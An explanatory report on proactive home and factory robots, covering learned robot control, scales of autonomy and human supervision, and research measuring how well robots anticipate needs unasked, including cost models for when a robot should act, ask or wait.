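# Autonomous AI agents in factories and homes and the oversight they require

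## What separates an AI assistant from a robot that acts on its own?

An AI assistant acts only when a person asks, and does only what the person asked for. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents in use are software that can search, write code or fill in forms. A smaller, newer group consists of robots with arms, wheels or legs. A trained neural network produces their movements, whereas older robots follow a program that an engineer wrote beforehand. Companies and laboratories are trying these newer robots in factories, warehouses and homes. A few research systems predict what someone will need and act before anyone asks.

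Everyday talk about robots that act on their own conflates several things. In an interview with IEEE Transmitter (2025), Keeley Crockett, a member of the engineers' association IEEE, explained "agentic AI" with an imagined robot whose owner has told it only to keep the house clean. The robot vacuums when it judges the floor dirty, does the dishes after dinner and puts things back in their places. It decides what needs doing, does the work without help, and presumably does it while its owner is elsewhere. Each of these can occur without the others, and a machine with only one raises quite different worries from a machine with all three.

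### Fixed programs and learned movement

A traditional industrial robot repeats a program, which someone writes by recording positions for the arm and adding instructions between them. To take a nut off a bolt, the program might move the arm to the nut, close the gripper, turn it half a turn and pull. If the force sensor registers resistance, the nut is still on, so the robot opens the gripper, goes back and turns again. If the sensor registers none, the robot stops. Even with that branch, an engineer can read the whole program before the arm moves and list everything the arm could do, because the same sensor reading always leads to the same movement. This makes the robot predictable, but not intelligent or harmless. If the bolt is ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it, and if someone's hand is where the nut should be, the gripper closes on the hand.

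A vision-language-action model replaces the list of positions with a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey 89 works and write their common core as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ is the information the robot has at time $t$: the images, the instruction and usually the positions of its own joints. $A_t$ is a short sequence of future movements, which engineers call a chunk. The policy, $\pi$, is a probability distribution that makes some movements more likely than others for a given scene and instruction. The robot typically carries out one drawn from that distribution.

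Some robots choose at random among the movements they have learned, because of how they are trained. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. RT-2, the first model of the kind (2023), encoded movements as if they were words; $\pi_0$, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes the aim as matching the distribution of expert demonstrators' behaviour. Experts vary; for example, one may reach round the left side of a jug and another round the right. A network that learned the average of the two would drive the hand into the jug, so designers have the network learn the full range of movements and pick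 one.

Many current models choose movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth movement. Given the same picture and words, new random numbers produce a different movement. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) measured this effect in an adaptation of $\pi_{0.5}$ (a successor to $\pi_0$) in which a planner sets waypoints and a smaller network turns them into movement. Erasing the target endpoint from the plan changed the movement only 0.6 per cent as much as redrawing the random numbers once did.

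The noise in that result is not very worrying by itself, since two different movements can both put the cup on the shelf. The plan's weak influence on the arm is more worrying. The smaller network also had access to the images and the instruction, so its training did not force it to rely on the waypoints, and a person reading the plan on a screen would have been reading something that barely controlled the arm. This is only one system, and the paper's purpose is to fix the fault, but the result is a reason to be careful about claiming that a robot is easy to follow because people can read its plan.

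Random sampling also accounts for only part of the unpredictability. If an engineer fixes the random numbers, or uses one of the models that need none, the network gives the same movement for exactly the same input. But a camera in a kitchen never delivers exactly the same input twice, and nobody can work out the effect of a slightly different picture by reading several billion numerical weights, so engineers have to test. Kadam and Parsa collect such tests on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks on which leading models succeed almost every time. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95 per cent to under 30. In another test, moving the objects slightly cut the success of $\pi_0$ and one other model from above 90 per cent to zero, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still achieved 38 per cent on one group of tasks. These simulations are a poor guide to how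 often a particular robot will fail in a particular kitchen, but they suggest that a long run of successes in one setting is weak evidence about the next.

Most of these models also use only current input. A robot that put a cup in the cupboard and shut the door a minute ago has no record of doing so unless its designers have added a memory. World-action models, a rival family, usually start from a network that has learned to generate video, and they predict what the cameras will show next along with the movement. Kadam and Parsa expect the strongest systems to need both approaches. The difference matters little here, because the predictions of world-action models are also probabilistic.

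Clearing up a kitchen takes a great many movements, and designers often put a planner above the movement model. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a study from Google DeepMind, set out the loop that such two-layer systems share:

1. A person gives an instruction, say "clear the table".
2. The planner, itself a vision-language model, looks at the camera images and whatever record it keeps, and writes a subgoal in ordinary words: "pick up the blue plate".
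3. The vision-language-action model turns that subgoal and the current image into movement, again and again.
4. Control passes back to the planner, which looks at the table afresh and writes the next subgoal.

*$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) describes a division in which the upper model determines which subtask is appropriate now and the lower model determines how to carry it out. The handover in step 4 is harder than it looks. Hu and colleagues tried having the planner estimate how long each movement would take when it set the subgoal. This worked worst of the three methods they compared, which they think is probably due to the "stochastic nature" of the lower model. A separate check on whether the subgoal had succeeded worked well, and where no such check is available, they recommend a plain timer of roughly four to eight seconds. A robot's planner therefore has trouble predicting how long it will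 take to pick up a plate, and a person watching is unlikely to do much better.

The whole system starts running at step 1, when a person tells the robot to clear the table. This is true however many subgoals the planner generates and however long the robot then works without help.

### Initiative, autonomy and supervision

Initiative is how far a system decides for itself that something needs doing. Autonomy is how much of a task it has been given it can carry out without human help. Supervision is a person's ability to see what the robot is doing, understand it and change or stop it in time. While initiative and autonomy describe the machine, supervision depends just as much on the person and the place. The same robot, running the same software, can be well supervised at noon and unsupervised at midnight.

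A welding arm on a car line has high autonomy because it makes thousands of welds with nobody touching it. But it has no initiative, so it will never detect that a door panel needs welding and start the job on its own. Supervising it is comparatively easy because a technician knows what the next movement should be and can recognise a wrong one.

When a home robot is operated remotely, a person elsewhere moves its arms using cameras and hand controllers. The operator notices the laundry and folds it through the robot, so the robot has neither initiative nor autonomy, although someone watching from the sofa may think it far more advanced than any welding arm. Supervision is uneven because the operator sees and controls every movement, while the person who lives in the house may have no idea what the robot will do next.

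A robot that detects dirty plates after dinner, infers that the meal is over and clears them away unasked has both initiative and autonomy. It is supervised if the family is still at the table and can say "leave that, I haven't finished", but not if they are upstairs. A supervisor could compare the welding arm's movement with its program, but here there is no program or instruction to compare with what the robot does. To spot a wrong action, she first has to work out what the robot has predicted that she wants.

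A system can also take initiative without acting on its own. It detects that something needs doing, suggests it, and waits for an answer, which is common in software. A robot might roll up to the table and ask whether it should clear the dishes. This may be the best arrangement for an anxious owner, although being asked twenty times a day would be tiresome.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, made a related distinction before learned robots arrived. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* separates who may switch automation on from what the automation does. A person or a computer can hold this invocation authority, or they can share it, with one suggesting and the other approving. The study reports that invocation authority and the kind of automation separately affect performance, workload and how well the operator knows what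 is going on. Invocation authority is narrower than initiative because it concerns who starts a function that designers have already defined. A home robot with initiative must also work out which of the many things it could do is worth starting.

### Patel and Chernova's three levels

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, September 2026) gives the most careful recent account of initiative in robots. Patel and Chernova, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, grade the help a robot gives by the information the robot lacks.

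At level 0, reactive assistance, the robot has exact information about what the person wants and what she will do next to get it. Patel and Chernova think such exact information exists only in rigid settings, where the person is absent or somebody has fixed the order of her actions in advance, as in manufacturing. The welding arm operates at this level. At level 1, collaborative proactive assistance, the robot has the person's goal but must infer from past behaviour how she likes to pursue it. For example, two people assembling the same piece of furniture may start at opposite ends. At level 2, unprompted assistance, the robot has neither kind of information, only the present state of the room and a record of what has happened there before.

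A higher level means that a robot has less to go on, not that it is better, and a level 2 robot may be very bad at its job. Unprompted assistance is attractive because it is the only one of the three levels that removes the burden of delegating, and explaining a job can take longer than doing it. Patel and Chernova cite research on domestic work in which the ideal helper identifies needs and acts without being asked, and user studies in which people preferred a robot that learns their habits to one that needs constant instruction.

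But how would one tell whether such a robot is any use? Nobody gave it an instruction, so there is no instruction to mark it against. Patel and Chernova compare two histories instead: what happens with the robot present, and what would have happened had the person acted alone. Each goal that gets completed has a value, $V$, which can depend on things the robot cannot observe (a cooked meal is worth more to a hungry person). Each action has a cost, $C$, which for the person may include effort, materials and tedium. The robot's worth is

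$$\Delta V - \Delta C,$$

where $\Delta V$ is the value achieved with the robot minus the value achieved without it, and $\Delta C$ is the total cost with the robot minus the total cost without it. The robot's own wear and electricity belong in the total, though researchers usually set them to zero.

A robot can raise this figure by reducing the person's workload, taking over tasks she would have done anyway. It can also add value by finishing something that would otherwise have gone undone, or by freeing her time for something else she values. It lowers the figure when it does the wrong thing and she has to correct it. A robot can be busy and dexterous all day and still have a negative worth, and in simulation some earlier methods added more work than they saved.

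### One breakfast at each level

The food in the following scene comes from Patel and Chernova's examples. The numbers are arbitrary and only illustrate how the measure behaves.

A woman makes scrambled eggs (three actions), toast (two) and hash browns (three) for breakfast before work. Each action costs her one unit, so making it all herself costs eight. Suppose breakfast is worth the same to her whether she or a robot makes it, and the robot's costs are zero.

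At level 0, she tells the robot to make the toast and hash browns, which costs her one unit, and she cooks the eggs. The robot has already learned her routine to the minute. Her cost is four units instead of eight, so $\Delta C$ is −4 and the robot is worth +4.

At level 1, she again spends one unit telling the robot that she is making the usual breakfast, but it doesn't know how she goes about it. It makes the toast right away, while she likes her toast hot and made last. Throwing out the cold toast takes her one unit, making more takes two, and cooking the eggs takes three, for a total of seven with the instruction. The robot is worth +1, all of it from the hash browns. If it learns over the following week to hold the toast back, its worth rises to +4.

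At level 2 she says nothing. The robot has a record of earlier mornings and starts on the toast and hash browns shortly before she comes down. If she wants eggs and the timing is right, she has only the eggs to cook, and the robot is worth +5, one more than at level 0 because she didn't have to ask. If she wants cereal today, she makes it herself, as she would have without the robot, and then spends three actions clearing away food she didn't want. In that case the robot is worth −3, not counting the wasted potatoes.

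Whether the unprompted robot is preferable then depends on how regular her habits are. Let $p$ be the share of mornings on which she wants eggs, and suppose that the robot prepares for eggs every day. Its average worth is $5p - 3(1-p)$, or $8p - 3$, which is positive if she wants eggs on more than three mornings in eight. A level 0 robot that waits for her word, however, is worth +4 on egg mornings and nothing on cereal mornings, when she leaves it alone, for an average of $4p$. The unprompted robot does better only if $p$ is above three quarters. If asking were twice as burdensome, the threshold would drop to three fifths. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore disagree without either being mistaken, because someone who lives by routine and finds delegating exhausting will want the unprompted robot, while someone who hates clearing up after other people's guesses will not.

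In the paper's example, the robot can also change what the woman wants to do. With the toast and hash browns taken care of, she may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. If she values the omelette at four units more and it takes two more actions, the robot's worth goes up by two. A record of the mornings before the robot arrived would not show this change. How much a mistake matters can also depend on how she responds. If the robot sets the cereal bowl on the counter when she meant to eat at the dining table, she can carry the bowl over, which loses one unit, or make her cereal at the counter, which loses nothing.

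The three terms help to find gaps in the framework. The levels do not record autonomy, so a robot that correctly predicts a need but has to call a remote operator to move its arms would still be at level 2. Supervision appears only as a cost of interaction, which Patel and Chernova list for untrusted robots along with answering the robot's questions and teaching it. Other things being equal, then, a robot is worth more if nobody monitors it. That is right as long as the robot does no harm, but a burned child is neither an uncompleted goal nor an extra chore. One could stretch the notion of cost to cover such an injury, but the measure was made for minor errors such as misplaced bowls. Patel and Chernova do mention, as future work, that robots should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

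It is also unclear what counts as having a goal. Patel and Chernova note that a goal can be as small as picking up an apple or as large as making breakfast. Crockett's owner gave her robot a goal once, and that goal may cover years of decisions about floors and dishes. The robot could be placed at level 1, because it has a goal, or at level 2, because nobody told it to vacuum this afternoon. By the definition of initiative used here, it clearly has a good deal, since it decides for itself that the floor needs cleaning. The more general the instruction, the more the machine decides, and an instruction such as "make my life easier" leaves nearly everything to it. The border between levels 1 and 2 therefore depends on how the request is worded, and a company could call the same product obedient or proactive without changing its code.

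### Older and newer scales of automation

Attempts to grade machines by their independence go back to work on controlling undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people on the surface could operate manipulators underwater, and most later scales derive from its ten-level scale. In the form that later writers usually reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1, and the person does everything. At level 2 it lists options, at level 3 it narrows them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person. It always tells the person afterward at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

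Most of the lower steps on the ten-step scale concern who chooses. Steps 7 to 9 concern what the person finds out afterwards, so they measure supervision even though they appear to measure autonomy. The scale reasonably places a remotely operated home robot near the bottom and a welding arm near the top, but it doesn't account for where the task came from. It starts with a decision that already needs to be made, and a robot that clears the table unasked differs from other robots mostly in what happened before that point.

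*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: getting information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. *What to Automate* (2013) takes two terms from this model. The type of automation is the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level is how control is divided between person and machine. The model had a partly practical motive, since the 2000 paper points out that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. A report for the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the resulting jobs, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

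The four functions suit learned robots better than the ten steps do. In the welding arm, only the acting is automatic, because a programmer did the analysing and deciding months earlier. The table-clearing robot performs all four functions on its own. Inferring from the plates that the meal is over is part of analysis, where many of its mistakes would probably occur. However, the model covers only the functions within a task, so a robot that analyses the scene on request could get the same ratings as one that does so all evening, looking for something to do.

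Recent scales for AI agents mostly derive from these earlier ones, through the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the scales by what they measure: the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. Different scales can use the same word for different roles. On a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" when it does substantial work but only when a person asks, whereas on a scale built around the user, the "consultant" is the person a fairly independent agent asks for advice.

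That user-centred scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Its five levels name what is left for the user to do:

- As an operator, she does the planning and the agent acts at her call.
- As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, she gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, she deals only with obstacles and signs off consequential steps.
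- As an observer, she can watch a log of what the agent does and use an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A maker can require a very capable agent to check with its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple jobs. This seems right, and it matters for robots because it means a maker cannot excuse a lack of human control as the natural result of progress. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

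The proposed way of measuring an agent's level of autonomy does not fit well with the argument. An evaluator would first run the agent with no human help and, if it fails to reach a set success rate, gradually add human involvement until it does. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. But an agent may need help because its designers made it ask or because it isn't very good, and an evaluator using this test would have trouble telling the two apart.

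A larger omission for robots is in how Feng and colleagues define the user, as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. Every level, including the top one, therefore begins with a request, and their worked example runs the same request through all five. A robot that clears the table unasked has no user under this definition. The only initiative on the scale is at the bottom, where an agent may offer suggestions but not act on them until the user agrees. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, comes closer to addressing initiative in its lowest level, which covers systems that are purely for assistance and "cannot initiate further actions without confirmation from users". That is nearly the definition of an assistant given at the start of this section, though the catalogue's higher levels again grade how much of a task the system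 completes alone.

The user-centred scale also assigns the person a role without establishing whether she can perform it. It places an approver who studies each request at the same level as one who taps "yes" from another room. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep an approver from becoming a rubber stamp, but leave the question open. With software, an inattentive approver can sometimes undo the damage the next morning, but when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil, she has only a second or two to act. The off-switch left to an observer is a safeguard only if the robot can safely stop suddenly.

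## How well can a robot judge what a person needs without being asked?

A robot that acts without being asked leaves people little time to stop a mistake, so it matters a lot how often it guesses right. Researchers have measured this mainly in simulation and on recorded video, with modest results. In a test by Patel and Chernova, the best method saved a simulated user about 18 per cent of her actions, while two other methods more than doubled her work.

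### From moved objects to a guess

Patel and Chernova divide unprompted assistance, their level 2, into three steps. The robot first sorts the person's past actions by goal (grounding), then predicts which goal she will pursue next and how (anticipation), and finally picks an action that should help her more than it inconveniences her (planning).

Grounding is hard because people do several things at once. A sample log in the paper contains only times, objects and places. At 8:10 a bowl goes from the cupboard to the table, and the remote control goes from the sofa to the TV stand. At 8:20 oatmeal, milk and a spoon go to the table too. A person reading this recognizes breakfast with some tidying in the middle, but a program has to work out that breakfast is an activity, that the remote control isn't part of it, and that eating cereal another day would be the same kind of event.

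Earlier methods avoided part of this work. Some infer the person's current goal from her first few actions and plan towards it, but a designer has to supply the list of possible goals and label the past actions. Such a robot can help only with a task she has already begun, and by the time it is fairly sure what the task is, there may be little left to do. Other methods don't infer goals. They learn which object she usually moves at which time, and move it first. SLaTe-PRO, which Patel and Chernova developed with a colleague in 2023, works this way, as does STREAK, a 2025 method that keeps learning as habits change. Both can predict that she will move the milk at 8:20 without representing what she will use it for.

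Patel and Chernova's new method, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), covers all three steps. For grounding, a language model reads each day's log and sorts the moves into named goals, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It adds a name when none fits, merges two names that mean the same activity, and may leave a stray move unassigned.

To anticipate what a person will do, GAP builds a graph for each goal that records which move tends to follow which, and how long after the start. A particle filter keeps a thousand guesses about which goals she has in progress and reweights them after each move. A separate neural network predicts which goal she will start next, and when.

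The planner then collects candidate moves from both sources, discards those with a confidence below 0.1, and scores the rest on three points. An earlier move of the same object must already have happened, since taking a bowl to the sink is no use before anyone has eaten from it. The time must be close enough to when she would need the object. She must also have tended to leave the object where the robot put it on earlier occasions. If she has just put an object back, GAP avoids repeating the placement she reversed for a short while.

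### A fixed record and a user who reacts

Researchers usually test such a method by replaying a record of somebody's day and checking whether the robot's predicted moves match the recorded ones. Because the robot can't affect the record, its mistakes don't carry over. If it predicts the wrong cupboard for a bowl, the next step still starts with the bowl in its proper place.

Patel and Chernova tested methods in a simulated home where the robot's changes persist. They took the routines from HOMER+, a dataset covering three simulated households over several weeks, and simulated the person in two ways. In the first, a language model responds when the robot does something that doesn't match the person's plan. It receives the day's history and the plan for the next two hours, then chooses whether the person leaves the object, puts it back or carries it to where they need it. In the second, a script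 follows the recorded schedule, for example by fetching a bowl at the usual time from wherever the robot has left it.

They scored the methods in two ways. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the robot's actions that helped, with recall, the share of the user's actions that the robot took over. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Net actions saved is the number of actions the user no longer has to perform minus the extra ones she performs to undo the robot's work, as a percentage of the actions she would have performed alone. A further column lists the number of disturbed actions, which she still performs but has to change because the robot has moved something.

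| Method | F1, fixed record | F1, LLM user | Net actions saved, LLM user | Disturbed actions, LLM user | Net actions saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Plain LLM | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Perfect foresight | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

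Of the two older methods, STREAK did better on the fixed record but far worse with the language-model user. Its score of minus 159.9 per cent means that the user performed about 160 extra actions for every hundred she would have performed alone. The researchers had already limited STREAK to two actions per time step, because its behaviour ran out of control without a limit. The plain LLM, a language model that reads up to two weeks of logs and predicts what to move next, did worst of all. GAP uses the same model to sort goals, so GAP's advantage can't come from that model alone.

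The perfect-foresight row shows the most a robot could save if it had the true list of future moves and acted one time step ahead. Even this robot saves the language-model user less than half of its actions, because people often move several things in quick succession and the robot can't move all of them first. GAP reached about 40 per cent of this maximum with the language-model user and 60 per cent with the scripted one.

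Much of the fall in F1 occurs because the robot's own moves are left in place, even when the user doesn't react to them. With the scripted user, who follows her schedule whatever the robot does, SLaTe-PRO still dropped to 0.264 and STREAK to 0.296. She never puts an object back just to undo the robot's move, so every method shows a positive saving in the last column. STREAK's mistakes with this user appear instead as disturbed actions, at 48.3 per cent.

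### Why errors feed on themselves

The older methods learned from homes where only a person moved things. Once the robot misplaces a bowl, the kitchen no longer looks like anything in its training data, so its next prediction is worse, and each further mistake makes the kitchen less like that data. The researchers also retrained every method every five days on everything that had happened so far, so the robot learned its own mistakes as part of the routine.

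Patel and Chernova describe this with a small model. A robot starts with an error rate $\varepsilon_0$, and each error raises the rate by a fixed amount $k$. After

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon_0}{k}$$

errors, it makes a mistake at every step. Suppose that it starts at 10 per cent and each error adds one percentage point. Ninety errors then suffice, and they take about 235 steps on average. A replayed record would show only about 23 errors over the same stretch, because it resets the kitchen each time. The model is harsher than real life, since nothing in it ever brings the error rate down, but it does explain how a method with a decent score on a record can collapse in a home.

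Leaving the robot's rejected actions out of the training data made things worse, lowering the net saving by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user and raising disturbed actions by 19.1. Patel and Chernova suspect that the training data then resembled the real home even less. In another test, the robots only watched until the last five days, so their training data did not include the effects of their own actions. SLaTe-PRO and GAP did better this way, but STREAK's saving fell from 20.3 per cent to almost nothing. Contaminated training data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and STREAK seems to have needed some experience of its own effects.

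GAP is less fragile than the older methods because a step counts as done regardless of who did it. If a person fetches the bowl for breakfast, GAP marks that step as done in its graph and continues. It also learns from rejection, which the older methods could not do.

### What a simulated user cannot show

The prompt for the language-model user describes someone who moves objects "to minimize your own effort". This simulated user never gets annoyed, worries about the robot's next move or switches it off. A real household would surely not put up with STREAK for a week, so the largest losses in the table are better evidence of instability than of how much housework people would actually have. The simulation also leaves out the physical difficulty of the work, since the robot never spills anything or drops a plate.

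Patel and Chernova also fixed the person's goals in advance, apart from letting her start one early, so their test can't show whether a robot frees her to do something better. The test counts every action the robot takes over as a benefit. GAP predicts what a person is about to do and does it for her, but she may water the plants because she enjoys it, and not want help even when the prediction is correct. Patel and Chernova's theory allows for this, because the cost of an action can include how much she enjoys it, but their experiment gives every action the same cost.

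Whether GAP is worth having depends on how much extra work each disturbance causes. For every hundred of the user's actions, it saved about 18 and disturbed about 12. If a disturbance adds no more than a few steps, the robot is worth having. If each one adds more than about one and a half ordinary actions, perhaps because she has to hunt for a bowl the robot put somewhere odd, the saving is gone. With the scripted user, the break-even point is about three actions per disturbance. Nobody has measured how much extra work these disturbances cause real people, and Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users.

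### A desk robot that learns one person's routine

A study with a real robot arm is closer to daily life, though it is very small. For *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, an October 2026 paper from the Korean institute KAIST, Lee, Park and colleagues filmed one person eating breakfast at a desk and then working there. They did this on five days, for about four minutes each time. The robot had six possible jobs: bring the cereal, bring the milk, put each of them away, put the bowl away and throw out a used wet wipe. The researchers labelled one frame per second, 1,146 in total, with the job the robot should start at that moment or with "no action", which was the right label for 673 of them.

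The system keeps a written memory of the routine, called Procedural Assistance Memory (PAM). It divides the activity into phases, such as preparing the meal, eating and working, and lists which cue calls for which job in each phase. The phases matter because the same sight can call for opposite actions, as when an empty bowl on the desk means "bring the cereal" before the meal and "put the bowl away" after it. Once a second, a vision-language model reads the memory and the latest images and picks a job or no action. At the end of each day, the same model uses the recording to rewrite the memory, which takes about a minute and involves no retraining.

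The memory helped most when the need depended on habit. On the first day, the system never detected that this person wanted milk after cereal. On the second, it called for milk in 87 per cent of the frames where it should have, and on the fifth, in 69 per cent. The same vision-language model without a memory stayed near zero throughout. Over the five days, the average delay before the system first called for a needed job fell from about five seconds to one. It still never caught more than about a quarter of the right moments to put the cereal away.

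The system also became more likely to act when it shouldn't. It correctly held back in 90 per cent of the no-action frames on the first day but in only 74 per cent on the fifth. On that last day, it would have called for an unneeded job in about 31 of 118 seconds. Some of those calls may have come only a moment too early, since the scoring treats each second separately. But Lee and colleagues also describe a clearer mistake, in which the person briefly picks up a familiar object with no intention of going further and the system starts the job anyway. They think the right response in such a case is often to ask, which their system can't do.

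On the first day after the person switched to a different routine, with vitamins in place of cereal, the model with the old memory found fewer of the needed jobs than the model without a memory. After one overnight rewrite, the old memory worked as well as one built from scratch. When the researchers left the memory unchanged, it remained worse than no memory for all five days. A robot that has learned someone's habits is therefore least reliable just after that person's life changes, for example when she falls ill or has a visitor.

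These predictions were made on recorded video, so they have the weakness Patel and Chernova exposed, that the person can't react to what the robot does. Lee and colleagues tested the arm's movements separately, with ten attempts at each job, and the arm succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts. A single network that had to both judge the need and move the arm succeeded in 23. Even the better system delivered the milk in only three of ten attempts, so a correct judgement would often have ended in a failed grasp.

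### Whether the help is socially acceptable

Someone may need help and still object to the way a robot gives it. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in May, tested whether vision-language models can tell acceptable unasked actions from unacceptable ones. It has 2,035 scenes (1,812 AI-generated images and 223 real photographs) from a robot's point of view, in places such as homes, hospitals, shops and temples. At least three people judged whether each of 3,171 possible actions would be proper for the robot to take, and the majority decided the label.

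The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 73.91 on an F1 measure that gives proper and improper actions equal weight, while people scored 89.63. Stronger models have appeared since, but they may not have closed the gap, because newer versions did not always do better in this test. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, scored slightly below Opus 4.6.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. People disagree about manners, and a human judge matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so about 72 per cent of the time, so the gap by this measure is about ten points instead of sixteen. A robot cannot reach a perfect score, because some actions will strike one member of a family as thoughtful and another as intrusive.

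GPT-5.5 was sometimes too forceful and sometimes too reluctant to help. In a pharmacy scene, it approved of sternly ordering a child away from dangerous medicines, where the annotators wanted something gentler. In another scene, a man was changing his clothes with the bedroom door open, and the model rejected closing the door for him, which the annotators considered appropriate. When a couple fell silent after a quarrel in a counsellor's office, the model rejected every kind of help, including offering a glass of water. Making the robot less willing to intervene would correct the first error but make the other two more common.

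When Fang and colleagues gave models a relevant text on social norms along with the picture, one weaker model gained almost nine points, but GPT-5.5, the strongest model, lost a fraction of a point. Perhaps it already has the rules but fails to identify when they apply. GPT-5.5 did especially well on politeness and privacy, while most models struggled with what Fang and colleagues call sensitivity, which depends on things people leave unsaid.

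The test has limits that probably matter at home. A still image doesn't show what happened a minute ago or the tone of the conversation. The annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity. The models also only had to judge an action that someone else had proposed, whereas a robot taking the initiative has to think of one first.

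### When to act, ask or wait

No robot will always guess right, so its designers have to decide how sure it should be before it acts. Horvitz set out a rule for making this decision in software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email the user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability and the likely benefits and harms of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

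The rule carries over to robots. Suppose that correct help saves the person $b$ minutes, wrong help costs her $c$ minutes, and the robot is right with probability $p$. Waiting counts as zero. Acting is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If correct help saves one minute and wrong help wastes three, the robot should act only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If wrong help wastes only one minute, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

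With the scripted user, 80 per cent of GAP's actions towards a goal she had already begun were right, as were 64 per cent of its preparations for a later goal. With the language-model user, the figures were 62 and 53 per cent. All four exceed the 50 per cent threshold that applies when an action the user has to undo loses her as much time as a right one saves, which is consistent with GAP saving her work under that condition. If each undone action loses her three minutes, only the 80 per cent figure is above the threshold, and in the other three cases the average person would be better off if the robot did nothing.

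By the same test, the desk robot's record on its fifth day is good enough for bringing the cereal (93 per cent precision) and the milk (84 per cent), but not for any of the four clearing-away jobs (34 to 71 per cent). A robot should therefore apply the threshold to each action rather than to its average across actions. It could also do less by acting only on its surest guesses, provided its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

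Suppose the robot asks first, the question takes the person six seconds (0.1 minutes), and she answers truthfully. The robot helps only if she says yes, so asking is worth $pb - 0.1$.

| Chance that the help is right | Act at once | Ask first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.20 min | +0.70 min | 0 |
| 64% | −0.44 min | +0.54 min | 0 |
| 62% | −0.52 min | +0.52 min | 0 |
| 53% | −0.88 min | +0.43 min | 0 |

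Asking is the best option in every row, including the one where acting at once would have been worthwhile. With these figures, the robot should wait below 10 per cent, ask between 10 and about 97 per cent, and act unasked above that. The range for asking shrinks as questions become more burdensome. At half a minute per question, it runs from 50 to 83 per cent, and at three quarters of a minute it disappears. The case for a robot that acts without asking therefore depends more on how much people mind being asked than on how clever the robot is.

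People may mind being questioned a good deal. The tenth question of the day is probably more irritating than the first, and a person who has to keep answering questions still has the work of delegating, even if she no longer has to notice the dirty plates herself. Horvitz's principles warn against bothering users needlessly, and LookOut was designed to withdraw politely if the user ignored it. When the program was unsure, he recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the hour of a meeting, for example, it opened the right week in the calendar. A kitchen robot that is unsure might likewise set out the bowl but leave the milk in the fridge.

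*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that decides at each step whether to ask a question, using ten simulated people in five simulated homes. The robot can ask what the person is trying to do or exactly what they need, so an answer can both prevent a mistake and show it the right way to help. Versions that could ask generally inferred people's intentions more consistently than versions that couldn't, especially when the person or the home changed from one day to the next.

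He and colleagues weigh accuracy against questions by dividing the share of correct help by one plus the average number of questions per step. This is a useful summary, but it treats every mistake as equally serious. A robot that never asks and is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks once at every step and is always right scores 0.5. That ranking may be fair for a robot that handles cereal bowls, but it would be a bad way to choose one that handles medicines. If a wrong action takes an hour to put right and a correct one saves a minute, acting without asking is worthwhile only when the robot has a more than 98 per cent chance of being right. If the damage can't be undone, perhaps no amount of saved time would justify the risk.

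Waiting is also hard for current systems. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) describes a robot that watches for changes in a scene and decides whether to help. The researchers added 150 awkward cases to their main test. In 60, the only correct response was to do nothing, for example because a scoop on the table suited none of the objects there. They found that when the scene gave too little evidence, the planner might still plan an action and commit to it. PAM's growing number of false alarms is a similar failing.

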